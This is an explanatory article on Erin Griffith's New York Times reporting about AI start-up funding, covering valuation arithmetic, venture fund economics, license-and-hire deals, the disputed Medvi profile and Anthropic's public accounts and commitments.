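# Erin Griffith's reporting on very large AI funding rounds, valuations and fears of a bubble

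## What has Erin Griffith covered, and how are AI start-ups valued?

Erin Griffith reports for The New York Times on start-ups (young private companies that aim to grow fast) and the venture capital firms that invest other people's money in them in exchange for shares. Since OpenAI, a San Francisco laboratory, released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, much of that money has gone into artificial intelligence, in amounts and at prices that software companies had not seen before. Investors, economists and reporters disagree over whether those prices are justified or a bubble.

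Griffith came to the subject from financial reporting. The Times hired her in June 2018 to cover start-ups and venture capital from San Francisco, according to the editors' announcement, published in Roush (2018), *NY Times hires Griffith to cover start-ups and VC*. She had been a senior writer at Wired and, before that, at Fortune, where she edited the newsletter Term Sheet. The me.sh career profile *Erin Griffith* also lists her as covering private equity and leveraged buyouts for Thomson Reuters from November 2007 to May 2010, a period that includes the 2008 financial crisis.

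Three of her Times articles follow the AI boom from its first weeks to the end of 2025:

- January 7, 2023. Griffith and Metz (2023), in *A New Area of A.I. Booms, Even Amid the Tech Gloom*, described the first rush of money into generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and sounds.
- July 2024. In *Investors Pour $27.1 Billion Into A.I. Start-Ups*, she reported that AI companies had taken nearly half of a quarter's start-up funding in the United States.
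- December 2025. Griffith, in *Lightspeed raised $9B+ across six AI funds* (the headline is a news aggregator's), wrote about the sums that venture firms themselves now have to raise to keep up with the cost of AI.

Several Times reporters have covered the AI boom, so it is easy to credit Griffith with stories she didn't write. For example, Isaac and Metz (2026) wrote *Anthropic Tops OpenAI to Become the World’s Most Valuable A.I. Start-Up*, about the $65 billion that Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, raised in May 2026, though the subject falls within Griffith's beat.

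### The first rush

The January 2023 article came out five weeks after ChatGPT, at a bad time for start-ups in general. In 2021, with interest rates close to zero, venture firms had put record sums into young companies at very high prices, and many of those firms never earned strong returns on them, as Temkin (2025) reported in *Lightspeed raises record $9B in fresh capital*. A crypto crash, poor stock prices and mass layoffs followed in 2022. Griffith wrote in July 2024 that many unprofitable tech start-ups had spent two years cutting costs, selling themselves or going out of business.

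Generative AI was the exception. Investors put at least $1.37 billion into it in 2022, across 78 deals, according to figures that Griffith and Metz took from PitchBook, a company that tracks private investment. That was almost as much as in the previous five years combined. The average deal was a little under $18 million, though a few large ones pull that figure up. Jasper and Stability AI both raised mega-rounds, meaning rounds of $100 million or more, in October 2022. Jasper, then a year old, raised $125 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion, and Stability AI, an image-generation company, raised $101 million at $1 billion. Anthropic's May 2026 round alone brought in about 47 times PitchBook's total for 2022.

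Griffith and Metz themselves wrote of a "gold rush" and a "frenzy", but the grand forecasts came from people with a financial stake in the field. Investors at the venture firm Sequoia Capital expected trillions of dollars of economic value. Niko Bonatsos of General Catalyst, another venture firm, compared the moment to the arrival of mobile phones and added, "Maybe bigger, too."

Eugenia Kuyda, who ran the chatbot company Replika, heard from more than 30 venture firms but took none of their money because her company was already profitable. Sharif Shameem raised $5 million within a few weeks for a searchable collection of AI-made images that had quickly reached a million users. Others worried about copyright or expected Google and its peers to crush the newcomers. Michael Dempsey, an investor at the venture firm Compound, said the downturn had left investors with a lull and they needed "something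 to tell their investors or themselves". He also complained that teams with no competence in AI were pitching themselves as AI companies. The word "bubble" doesn't appear in the article, but Dempsey's remark about the lull suggests how one could form, with investors funding AI partly because they had no more exciting place to put their money.

### How a venture firm makes money

The people Dempsey called "their investors" are the limited partners, who supply nearly all the cash. Temkin lists endowments, pension plans and sovereign wealth funds among them. The firm pools their money in a fund and buys shares in start-ups. It can't return much cash until a start-up is sold or lists on a stock exchange, which usually takes years.

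For this the firm typically charges about 2% of the fund each year and keeps about 20% of any profit. If a $1 billion fund triples, the profit is $2 billion and the firm keeps around $400 million of it, on top of its fees. If the fund loses money, the limited partners bear nearly all of the loss and the firm still keeps its fees. A firm that stays out of a boom altogether forgoes the profit share and will struggle to raise its next fund. According to Venture Unlocked's *Crazy, and Rational*, an essay by an investor with 27 years in and around private markets, one cause of high prices is that "nobody in the chain gets paid to sit out".

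Lightspeed, the firm in Griffith's December 2025 article, has a new $980 million fund for the earliest investments and another of $1.2 billion for the stage after that, according to Newcomer's *Big VCs raise billions in fresh capital*. Two more vehicles, one with a single investor, let the biggest limited partners own more of the firm's large AI investments. Lightspeed's managers told the Times that they had found new backers in places including Australia, Scandinavia and Mexico. Dash (2026), in *Cancer Capital*, argues that most people have no idea how far venture capital has moved from the way it used to work, and Lightspeed's single-investor vehicle is a fair example of that change.

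Limited partners also call when they get nervous. In January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek showed that it could build a powerful model for far less money than most experts had thought possible. Over the following days, Jordan Jacobs of Radical Ventures, a Toronto firm, took half a dozen calls from his firm's backers, according to The New York Times' *They Invested Billions. Then the A.I. Script Got Flipped*. Two years earlier, Jacobs had told Griffith and Metz that people had spent four and a half years thinking his firm was "nuts" and had recently decided that its partners were "geniuses".

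### From a share price to a valuation

In a funding round, a private company sells new shares to investors. The first is usually the seed round, followed by Series A, Series B and so on. Rounds used to be a year or two apart. Fortune's *AI startup valuations are doubling and tripling within months* (2025) reported that Lovable, a coding start-up, raised a $15 million seed round in February 2025 and a $200 million Series A at a $1.8 billion valuation by July.

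Nobody pays $1.8 billion in such a deal. The valuation is the price of the few shares that changed hands, multiplied by all the shares there are. Suppose a company has 9 million shares and sells 1 million new ones at $100 each. It receives $100 million. There are now 10 million shares, and at $100 apiece they come to $1 billion. That is the post-money valuation, because it includes the cash that has just arrived. Subtract the cash and $900 million is left, the pre-money valuation. The new investors own 1 million shares out of 10 million, or 10%. In general:

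post-money valuation = pre-money valuation + new cash

new investors' stake = new cash ÷ post-money valuation

In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a pre-money valuation of $900 billion. That made the post-money valuation $965 billion, so the new investors got 65/965, or about 6.7%, of the company. Dividing by 900 instead, a common mistake, gives 7.2%. Existing shareholders' portions shrank slightly, so an owner of 10% before the round had about 9.3% after it.

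Anthropic's valuation can correctly be given as $900 billion or $965 billion, depending on whether it includes the money raised in the round. Isaac and Metz used the pre-money valuations, which exclude that money, of $900 billion for Anthropic and $730 billion for OpenAI. Venture Unlocked used the post-money valuations of $965 billion and $852 billion. The $122 billion difference for OpenAI matches the amount raised given in Feedbagel's *AI boom leaves hundreds of pre-ChatGPT startups stranded as investor focus shifts*. Wolf Street's *AI Makes Past Hype Cycles Look Tame* (2025) gives the post-money valuation and the cash raised for two earlier rounds, so their pre-money valuations can be calculated by subtraction.

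| Round | Pre-money ($bn) | New cash ($bn) | Post-money ($bn) | New investors' stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 260 | 40 | 300 | 13.3% |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | 170 | 13 | 183 | 7.1% |
| OpenAI, last round before May 2026 | 730 | 122 | 852 | 14.3% |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | 900 | 65 | 965 | 6.7% |

Comparing one company's pre-money valuation with another's post-money valuation distorts the gap between them. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI was $170 billion before the new money and $113 billion after it. Mixing the two measures makes the lead either $48 billion or $235 billion, depending on which company's post-money figure is used.

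Existing shareholders' gain between rounds runs from the last post-money valuation to the new pre-money one. Isaac and Metz wrote that Anthropic's value had risen to nearly two and a half times the $380 billion of about three months before. That matches the pre-money figure of $900 billion, which is about 2.4 times $380 billion. Using the post-money figure of $965 billion would have pushed the multiple above 2.5, but part of that increase is the cash investors put in during the round.

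A start-up can be valued in a deal that brings it no new cash. In the January 2023 deal that Griffith and Metz described, OpenAI's employees were to sell up to $300 million of their existing shares to outside investors in a tender offer, at a valuation of about $29 billion. The price of roughly 1% of the company would therefore have set the valuation of the whole. Griffith and Metz cautioned that OpenAI's origins as a nonprofit made its exact valuation hard to determine.

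Venture investors usually buy preferred shares, which give them the right to take their money out first if the company is sold. Headline valuations ignore this difference because they multiply the price of the preferred shares, $100 in the earlier example, by every share in the company. If a buyer later paid only $400 million for that company with 10 million shares, the new investors' 10% would be worth $40 million, but their preferred shares would let them take back their full $100 million. The other holders would divide the remaining $300 million and get about $33 a share.

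### What a bubble is, and why private prices are hard to test

A bubble is a period in which prices rise well beyond what later earnings can justify, and then fall. It is hard to identify during a boom because those earnings are not yet known.

Even so, people have tried to identify a bubble early. Chicago Booth Review's *Is A.I. Startup Funding a Rerun of the Dot-Com Bubble?* (July 2023) compared AI funding with the internet boom that burst in 2000. In *Warning*, a 2025 opinion piece in the Times, the former White House economists Bernstein and Cummings recalled the dot-com collapse and the 2008 housing crisis and said that the stock market again looked like a bubble.

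Griffith had seen an earlier bubble scare pass. In *The Tech Bubble Conversation Is Dead*, a column for Fortune, Griffith (2017) recalled that the technology boom had seemed close to collapse in late 2015. Big investors were retreating after bad bets, and people were talking about missed revenue targets and cash crunches. By September 2017 the conversation was over, as her headline put it. Anyone who had sold in 2015 because of the bubble talk would have been years too early, since the boom of 2021 and the downturn of 2022 were still to come.

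Investors constantly test a public company's price. Its shares trade every day, it has to publish its accounts, and sceptics can bet against it by selling borrowed shares. A start-up negotiates its price privately, once every few months or years, with the investors who most want to get in. Someone who thinks the price is absurd can only decline to buy, which doesn't affect the valuation. The next round may then change the valuation sharply within months. OpenEvidence, a medical AI company, went from $2.5 billion in July 2025 to $6 billion in October, according to Fortune.

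Outsiders can't easily check such a price against the business either. Investors often work from annualized revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Anthropic's May 2026 round valued the company at about 20 times the $47 billion in annualized revenue that Venture Unlocked reports. But start-ups don't all calculate annualized revenue the same way. Fortune's *When the music stops the unravelling of AI companies flawed valuations* (2026) warns that the figure used to be based on subscriptions but now often includes one-off and usage-based contracts, which are much harder to predict.

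Private companies' valuations can also stay too high for years because nobody trades their shares. The Next Web's *AI is crushing startup valuations for companies that raised before ChatGPT existed* describes many software companies that still carry 2021 valuations no buyer would pay. Raising money would mean accepting a much lower price and deeply cutting the stakes of employees and early investors, so these companies put it off and keep the old valuation.

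A start-up's valuation is properly tested only when somebody buys the whole company or the public can trade its shares. According to Venture Unlocked, the AI coding company Cursor went from a valuation of about $2.5 billion in December 2024 to $29.3 billion in November 2025, and SpaceX then bought it for $60 billion. The rise had looked like mania to some. The earlier investors made a lot of money, but the sale doesn't show whether SpaceX overpaid. It is hard to imagine a buyer for a company priced at $965 billion. In September 2025, when Anthropic was valued at $183 billion, Wolf Street saw no way for Anthropic's late investors to get their money out except a huge stock-market listing.

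## What did she report about the largest rounds, and why did investors pay?

At the start of July 2024, Griffith reported PitchBook figures showing that AI start-ups in the United States had raised $27.1 billion from April to June, nearly half of the $56 billion that all American start-ups raised. The overall total had grown by 57% in a year and was the highest for any quarter in two years. The amounts have since become far larger. Private AI companies raised about $242 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Crunchbase count in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI investment ticker*, though that figure is worldwide.

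Griffith picked out three deals:

- CoreWeave, which rents computing power to AI companies, raised $1.1 billion by selling shares and then borrowed $7.5 billion. Its valuation was $19 billion.
- Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, raised $1 billion at a valuation of $13.8 billion.
- xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, raised $6 billion at a valuation of $24 billion.

Together the three companies sold $8.1 billion of shares. That was 30% of the quarter's AI total, with xAI alone accounting for 22% of the total. If xAI's $24 billion valuation was post-money, its new investors got a quarter of the company.

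CoreWeave's debt was nearly seven times what it raised from shareholders. Shareholders own part of a company and have no right to get their money back. Lenders own none of it and earn only interest, however well it does, but the company has to pay that interest and repay the loan on schedule even when business is bad. If the company fails, lenders collect before any shareholder, even one with preferred shares.

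Borrowing let CoreWeave's owners keep more of the company. Selling another $7.5 billion of shares at a pre-money valuation of $19 billion would have given new investors about 28% of it. The drawback of a loan is the fixed interest payments, which at an assumed rate of 10% would be $750 million a year before CoreWeave repaid any of the debt. Lenders also like collateral they can seize. A company that rents out chips can pledge the chips, but a laboratory whose main asset is its researchers has less to offer.

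### Little downside, enormous upside

Griffith gave the investors' reasoning in her own voice, writing that people who back fast-growing start-ups lose little if they are wrong about the next big thing and gain enormously if they are right.

Suppose a venture firm puts $100 million into each of ten start-ups. Nine fail, losing the firm $900 million. The tenth returns $3 billion, thirty times what the firm paid, so the fund still triples. Avoiding one of the failures would have saved the firm $100 million, but missing the tenth company would have cost it $3 billion. A firm in that position should therefore err on the side of investing.

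But the price matters a great deal. Suppose competition for the tenth company had tripled its valuation before the firm invested. The same $100 million would have bought a third as many shares, which would have returned $1 billion. The fund would only have got its money back, before fees, even though the company had done just as well. To triple the fund at that price, the firm would need three such winners out of ten.

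Griffith's one-sentence version of the argument omits the price investors pay, which is the argument's weakest point. The more investors believe the argument, the more they bid up the price of the same few companies. "Little downside" also describes the firm's managers, who collect guaranteed fees, better than it describes the firm's limited partners.

The mood among investors had changed quickly. In 2023 Tom Loverro of the venture firm IVP predicted a "mass extinction event" for start-ups and told them to cut costs. By the summer of 2024 he had declared a "Great Reawakening." His new advice, which did not address valuations, was to "pour gas" on growth because the AI train was leaving the station.

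### Character.AI and the license-and-hire deal

Some of the start-ups that investors had rushed into were soon struggling, and large technology companies offered them a way out through license-and-hire deals, in which the large company hires a start-up's leaders and licenses its technology without buying the start-up. Griffith and Metz explained these deals in *New AI deal* in August 2024, using the chatbot company Character.AI as an example. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had left Google because they found it too slow, and had raised nearly $200 million.

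Google agreed to pay $3 billion, according to two people with knowledge of the deal. In return it got both founders, roughly a fifth of the staff and a license to Character.AI's technology. About $2.5 billion of that was to buy out the company's shareholders. Its last valuation had been $1 billion, so its investors made two and a half times their money in two years. Shazeer, who owned 30% to 40%, stood to net between $750 million and $1 billion. Fortune (2026) gave a lower price of $2.7 billion, and OODA Loop (2024), summarizing a news report from the week after the announcement, gave a licensing fee of $2 billion.

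Three people who had been involved in such deals told Griffith and Metz that the big technology companies wanted to get ahead in AI while sidestepping regulators. According to OODA Loop's summary, Google and Character.AI had considered an outright purchase but concluded that regulators were unlikely to allow it.

Kazimirov (2025), in *Mergers & Cooptive Acquisitions*, explains that the alternative to a merger is hard to stop because an antitrust agency can ask a court to block a merger but can't get an injunction to keep engineers from changing jobs. Kazimirov therefore looks for circumstantial evidence that the larger company wanted to remove a rival, such as an exclusive license, an unusually high price or a product that the buyer drops. The evidence on Character.AI is mixed. Google paid well above the company's last valuation, but its license was non-exclusive, as The Decoder reported.

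Two earlier, similar deals paid investors less. Amazon gave the start-up Adept, which had raised $414 million, at least $330 million and hired many of its employees. Microsoft agreed to pay Inflection more than $650 million and hired nearly all of its staff. Most investors in the two start-ups got their money back, people familiar with the deals told Griffith and Metz.

The fee alone can't explain the payout to Inflection's investors. They had put in $1.5 billion, according to Infinity Compliance's *The new AI deal*, a longer copy of the article. According to *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection*, they were to receive either $1.10 or $1.50 for each dollar, partly from cash the company still had. Even the lower rate comes to $1.65 billion, so about $1 billion would have had to come from money Inflection had raised but never spent.

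These deals reduce the investors' risk. If the nine failures in the earlier example had each returned the money invested in them, the fund would have ended with $3.9 billion instead of $3 billion. Even at the tripled entry price, the fund would have nearly doubled, to $1.9 billion. But a venture firm can hardly count on such a deal, which requires a tech giant that wants the start-up's researchers and regulators who don't intervene. The Federal Trade Commission was already looking into whether Microsoft should have notified it of the Inflection deal, and O'Brien and Parvini reported that Senator Ron Wyden wanted an investigation of Amazon's deal with Adept.

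The employees who stayed did worse. Griffith and Metz wrote that these workers got no share of the proceeds and that the deals left behind "orphaned corporate entities." Only two people stayed at Inflection. Amazon took the researchers who had built Adept's technology, but not the teams working on product and sales. Sebastian Thrun, who founded Google's self-driving car project, objected that everyone who helps build a company deserves a reward, and that Silicon Valley depends on it.

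Character.AI bought out its investors and distributed the ownership among its remaining employees, according to Grapevine's *Character.ai Shifts Focus to Consumer Products Post $2.7bn Google Deal*, a summary of a Financial Times report. It was unclear how much those shares were worth, since the company had lost its founders and was giving up building its own models. Days after the announcement, Dominic Perella, the former general counsel who had become interim chief executive, faced about 100 employees at a staff retreat in Napa. He was prepared for them to yell, and they grilled him about the company's future, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Founders Jump Ship for Big Tech, Leaving Colleagues Stranded* (2025).

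### Lightspeed's $9 billion

By 2025, a venture firm needed billions of dollars to own a meaningful part of the winning start-up. In December 2025, Lightspeed announced more than $9 billion in new funds, the most it had ever raised. Griffith traced this to the start-ups' costs in a report that Low (2025) reproduced in *VCs Feel Compelled To Raise Billions To Keep Up*. These companies spend heavily on chips and data centers, so they raise very large rounds, and a firm needs a very large fund to buy a serious share of one.

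The sizes below come from Lightspeed's announcement, and the purposes come from Renbarger and Weber's (2025) Newcomer article, *Big VCs Raise Billions in Fresh Capital While Overall Industry Fundraising Sags*.

| Fund | Size ($bn) | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Fund XV-A | 0.98 | Seed and Series A rounds |
| Fund XV-B | 1.20 | Large Series A and some smaller Series B rounds |
| Select VI | 1.80 | Large stakes in fast-growing companies at the next stage |
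| Opportunity Fund III | 3.30 | Later rounds, split between new companies and ones Lightspeed already backs |
| Co-Investment Fund I | 0.60 | Lets certain limited partners invest alongside Lightspeed |
| Single-investor vehicle | 1.25 | Gives one investor more of specific deals |

Less than a quarter of the money is for Lightspeed's two early-stage funds. Griffith wrote that the largest, $3.3 billion fund was for "pouring more gas on the fire" of hits such as Anthropic, xAI and the French company Mistral. According to Renbarger and Weber, only half of that fund, about $1.65 billion, is for companies Lightspeed already backs.

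The cost of keeping a stake in a company can grow quickly, as it did with Anthropic. Early in 2025 Lightspeed agreed to invest $1 billion in Anthropic, the largest check the firm had ever written. The valuation was $61.5 billion, according to Capital Brief's *Anthropic raises $5.6b as valuation triples*, so the check bought about 1.6% of the company. To stay at 1.6%, an investor has to buy 1.6% of the new shares in every later round. That would have cost about $210 million in Anthropic's $13 billion round of September 2025 and nearly $1.1 billion in its $65 billion round of May 2026. The second amount is more than the original check and more than all of Fund XV-A.

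Lightspeed had reorganized itself around such bets. After its top partners met in the spring of 2023 to discuss ChatGPT, one of them, Bejul Somaia, directed the entire firm to focus on AI. He and the co-founder Ravi Mhatre began sitting in on every AI pitch, and the firm replaced some partners with people who knew the field. Lightspeed had just agreed to the $1 billion investment when DeepSeek released its cheap model. The firm went ahead, and in September it helped lead the next round at three times the valuation. While Mhatre was asking prospective backers for money, they asked him about a bubble. He told them that he didn't see one, because there was so much substance behind the hype.

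Most other venture firms had a bad year. Renbarger and Weber reported from PitchBook data that only 1,117 venture funds worldwide had finished raising money in 2025 by mid-December, compared with nearly 2,100 in 2024. Griffith wrote that the ten largest firms took 43% of the money raised.

Her explanation starts with the shortage of stock-market listings, which left limited partners waiting for cash from their older funds. Some were also nervous about the economy. With less to commit, they favored established firms, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Lightspeed Closes Record $9 Billion Fund* also reported. Lightspeed had three recent listings (Rubrik, Netskope and Navan) and could also get its backers into Anthropic. Samir Kaji of Allocate told Newcomer that limited partners were seeking "white truffle" assets, meaning the few giant AI companies that everyone wanted, and were turning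 to the large firms with access to them.

The limited partners may not have been right. A small fund that invests early pays a much lower price, and the ten-company example shows how much that is worth, but the fund has to find the winner before everyone else does. Renbarger and Weber noted that the oldest funds of Andreessen Horowitz, another giant firm, had performed very well, while its newer and much larger ones were still unproven. Large funds pay their managers well whatever the returns. At the usual 2% fee, $9 billion brings in about $180 million a year, though vehicles for co-investors often charge less.

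In August 2026 Lightspeed was seeking $600 million for a continuation fund, which buys shares from a firm's older funds so that their investors can cash out without waiting for the companies to be sold or listed. The fund was to hold stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and three other companies. Dina (2026) pointed out in *Lightspeed's continuation fund* that Lightspeed would be both selling the shares and managing the fund that bought them. That is awkward because the old investors want a high price and the new ones want a low price.

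Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026. By then Lightspeed had invested more than $3 billion in it, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic创纪录IPO* (2026), and the stake was worth about $25 billion, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*. That is roughly eight times what Lightspeed invested. Iconiq, which had invested more than $6 billion since 2025, held shares worth more than $26 billion, a little over four times their cost. Sound Ventures had turned $435 million into $7 billion, about sixteen times its investment, according to John (2026) in *Sound Ventures turned $435 million into a $7 billion Anthropic stake*. Since all three firms invested in the same company, their returns differ almost entirely because of the share prices they paid. The gains stay on paper until the firms sell their shares or distribute them to their limited partners.

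## Do AI start-ups earn enough to cover their computing costs?

Griffith's July 2024 article, which the Deccan Herald reprinted, cites an analysis of 125 AI start-ups by Kruze Consulting, an accounting and tax advisory firm. Computing made up an average of 22% of their expenses in the first three months of 2024, compared with 10% at other software companies. Healy Jones, Kruze's vice president of financial strategy, said it was "no wonder" that venture firms were throwing money at AI start-ups, which were growing faster than other start-ups but "clearly need the money".

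Kruze's 22% is computing's share of spending. It leaves out revenue, so it doesn't show whether start-ups earn enough to cover their computing costs. Suppose two start-ups each spend $1 million a quarter, including $220,000 on computing, which makes Kruze's measure 22% for both. If the first has sales of $2 million and the second has sales of $100,000, the first makes a profit of $1 million and the second loses $900,000.

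The share can also rise without more spending on computing. A software company that spends $100,000 on computing and $900,000 on everything else has a computing share of 10%. If it cuts its other spending to $355,000, the share rises to 22%. This may partly explain Kruze's result, since AI can replace some of the staff a start-up would otherwise hire. Siqi Chen, whose start-up Runway Financial makes finance software, told Griffith that "AI can do the job of 1.5 people". Griffith didn't say how Kruze chose the 125 companies, and their average is a poor guide to the few laboratories that spend billions.

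### Gamma and the companies that rent their models

In February 2025 Griffith wrote about start-ups that grow with very small teams, including Gamma, which makes software for creating presentations. That spring Gamma had 30 employees and $50 million in annual recurring revenue (annualized revenue from subscriptions), according to Upstarts Media's *Meet Gamma, A Low-Profile AI Startup That’s Actually Profitable*. It had been profitable since early 2024 and had more money in the bank than the $23 million it had raised in total.

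By late 2025 Gamma had passed $100 million in recurring revenue with about 50 people, according to The Next Web's *The $2.1 Billion "worst idea ever"*. That is about $2 million per employee, roughly four times as much as at the software company Salesforce. Gamma then raised another $68 million, although it already covered its costs. The deal valued it at $2.1 billion, about 21 times its recurring revenue, which is close to the multiple investors paid for Anthropic in May 2026. Gamma is a success story, and neither a small staff nor a lot of funding guarantees one. Its competitor Tome raised $81 million and hired 60 people before moving on to something else.

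Gamma needs so little capital because it doesn't have to build a leading AI model. Its product combines multiple models, according to *Grant Lee* (Lee, Moore and Wang, 2025), a podcast page from Gamma's investor Andreessen Horowitz. A company that rents a model doesn't have to buy chips, and it pays the model's developer according to use, so its bill grows only as fast as the use of its product. Suppose a start-up charges each customer $20 a month and pays $5 for the model use that customer generates. With 100,000 customers, it takes in $2 million a month and pays $500,000 for model use, which leaves $1.5 million for salaries and everything else.

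A company that builds an AI model has to spend most of the money before it knows how many customers it will get. It pays for researchers, experiments and training, and reserves chips for the demand it expects. Then it pays to run the model each time somebody uses it. PitchBook (2026) estimated that Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, was about 44% in the second quarter of 2026. At that margin, a developer that had spent $3 billion on training a model would need about $6.8 billion in sales to recover it, and by then would probably have started paying for the next model.

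The roughly $90 million that Gamma had raised in total would have covered Anthropic's operating expenses for about half a day in the third quarter of 2026.

Gamma's profits therefore don't show whether AI as a whole earns enough to cover its computing costs. A developer that rents out its model for less than the model costs to develop and run subsidizes companies like Gamma with its investors' money. Those companies can look very efficient for as long as the investors accept the losses. If the developer later raises its prices, the companies lose part of their profit.

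### The two-person "$1.8 billion company"

In April 2026 Griffith profiled Medvi, an online seller of weight-loss drugs with an even smaller staff. Matthew Gallagher started it from his house in Los Angeles with $20,000 and more than a dozen AI tools. Medvi had $401 million in sales in 2025, its first full year, and Gallagher then hired his brother. "A $1.8 billion company with just two employees?" Griffith wrote, adding that AI made this increasingly possible.

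Medvi's $1.8 billion figure was a projection of its 2026 sales, not a valuation. Griffith wrote that the company had raised no outside funding and had "no official valuation", in a passage that Techdirt's *The New York Times Got Played By A Telehealth Scam* quotes. According to Techdirt, the projection extrapolated sales from the first part of the year to the whole year. The Times checked Medvi's financial records to verify its revenue and profits.

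The staff count is also misleading, because a partner company, OpenLoop Health, handled doctors, pharmacies, shipping and compliance. Dividing $1.8 billion by two employees gives $900 million each, 450 times Gamma's figure, mostly because other companies' employees did so much of the work.

Critics were angrier about what Griffith had left out. Drug Discovery and Development reported that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had sent Medvi a warning letter on February 20, about six weeks before the profile. The agency said Medvi's site falsely suggested that the company compounded its own drugs, and it objected to claims that implied FDA approval. In March, plaintiffs in a class action accused Medvi of using marketers who sent deceptive spam. Drug Discovery and Development also found more than 5,000 active advertisements for Medvi on Meta's platforms, many of them in the names of invented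 physicians such as "Professor Albust Dongledore".

At least one statement in the profile was wrong. Griffith wrote that Gallagher had replaced Medvi's doctored before-and-after photographs with pictures of real customers. Maggie Harrison Dupré of Futurism, who had reported on Medvi's marketing a year earlier, found that in March the site still showed people who looked AI-generated. They had the same names and weight losses as the people in the original pictures, but different faces.

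Techdirt called for a full retraction. The Times instead added the FDA letter and the class action to the article, and its editors conceded in a note that the piece "should have included that information", according to Harrison Dupré in *New York Times Makes Substantial Changes to Article*.

Gallagher replied that his company had never received a letter from the FDA. He said the agency's complaint concerned an affiliate, an outside marketer that earns money by sending customers to Medvi, and that Medvi had made it remove the material. But the FDA had addressed the letter to Medvi LLC. Harrison Dupré reported in *AI-Powered Drug Marketer Medvi Responds After Allegations About Fake Doctors and Patients* that Gallagher didn't answer when asked whether Medvi LLC was his company. He also said Medvi now banned ads with AI-generated doctors, but he didn't address the invented patients.

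The criticism doesn't disprove Medvi's sales, but it undermines the explanation for them. Techdirt argues that deceptive marketing sold the drugs and that AI only made the marketing cheaper to produce. Sales that depend on such advertising could shrink quickly if regulators intervene, so a few good months are a poor basis for a full-year projection. Even if Medvi's story were entirely true, it would be weak evidence that companies selling AI can pay for their chips, because Medvi sells drugs.

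### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's stock-market filing, which includes its accounts, is much better evidence. The figures below come from *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

| Anthropic, 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
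| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

Anthropic's revenue covered all its operating expenses, including computing, in the second quarter but fell slightly short in the third. Revenue grew by about $5.4 billion between the two quarters, while expenses grew by $6.9 billion. Anthropic mainly blamed computing power bought under short-term commitments, which "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year deals.

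It also cited $2 billion in non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations to charity. Without those charges, Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion in the third quarter. The adjusted margin leaves out both these charges and the shares that Anthropic gives its employees as pay. Leaving out the charity program is reasonable when judging whether AI revenue covers computing costs. Employees' shares are harder to ignore, because without them Anthropic would presumably have to pay its researchers more cash.

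The fall in the adjusted margin is more worrying than the small operating loss. By this measure, Anthropic kept 15 cents of each dollar of revenue, down from 19, even though it was selling far more. Price cuts and discounts, which benefited companies that rent its models, also reduced its revenue growth between the two quarters by about $600 million.

Anthropic's net loss for the quarter was $23.3 billion, about 41 times its operating loss. Most of the difference came from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. If an investor lends a company $1 billion that can be exchanged for shares worth $1 billion, and the share price then doubles, the company owes the investor shares worth $2 billion. Under Anthropic's accounting treatment, the extra $1 billion counts as a loss, although no cash has left the company. Anthropic's net loss was so large partly because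 investors valued the company more highly than before.

The effect was even bigger over the first nine months of 2026. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion and a net loss of $104 billion, of which $94 billion was an accounting charge related to financing agreements. Without that charge, the loss would still have been about $10 billion.

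### The $895 billion in commitments

Anthropic's spending commitments matter more than either loss. It has committed about $895.4 billion, mostly to computing and infrastructure. That total excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in other computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Together, the two amounts exceed $1 trillion.

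AP reported that $70 billion of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments was due within 12 months. Four quarters of revenue at the third quarter's level would total $68 billion, not quite enough to cover that amount, let alone salaries and other costs. But Anthropic also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, more than twice what was due in the next year. The later commitments are riskier. At the third quarter's pace, Anthropic would need about 13 years of revenue to pay the full $895.4 billion, so it is relying on continued fast growth.

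Anthropic signed the long contracts in response to the expensive computing that pushed it into an operating loss. Long-term capacity is cheaper, but Anthropic has to pay for it even if the customers never come, whereas a company can stop renting short-term capacity when customers leave. CoreWeave took a similar risk when it borrowed $7.5 billion in 2024.

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed to a still rapid 47% in the third quarter, from 144% in the second. Before the public filing, PitchBook calculated that Anthropic would need a gross margin of 40% to 50% and revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 to justify its valuation. PitchBook's estimate of Anthropic's second-quarter gross margin fell within that range, but the revenue target is five to nearly seven times what Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter pace.

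### OpenAI's missing $20 billion

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026, so there is no public filing to compare with Anthropic's on profits or commitments. The latest figures for OpenAI are for revenue and come mostly from leaks and what the company told investors.

In October 2026 OpenAI told investors that its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of September. Earlier reports had put it at $70 billion, and the lower figure sent AI shares down. *FT* (Рождественская, 2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, presented the change as a lower forecast for the year's revenue, but annualized revenue isn't a forecast. If OpenAI earned less earlier in the year, its revenue for the calendar year can be well below $50 billion.

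People familiar with the matter attributed the gap to different ways of counting revenue, according to *OpenAI，营收不及预期* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news service 财联社. Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners such as Amazon and Google as revenue. OpenAI doesn't count such sales the same way, and the $70 billion came from investors' attempts to compare the two companies directly.

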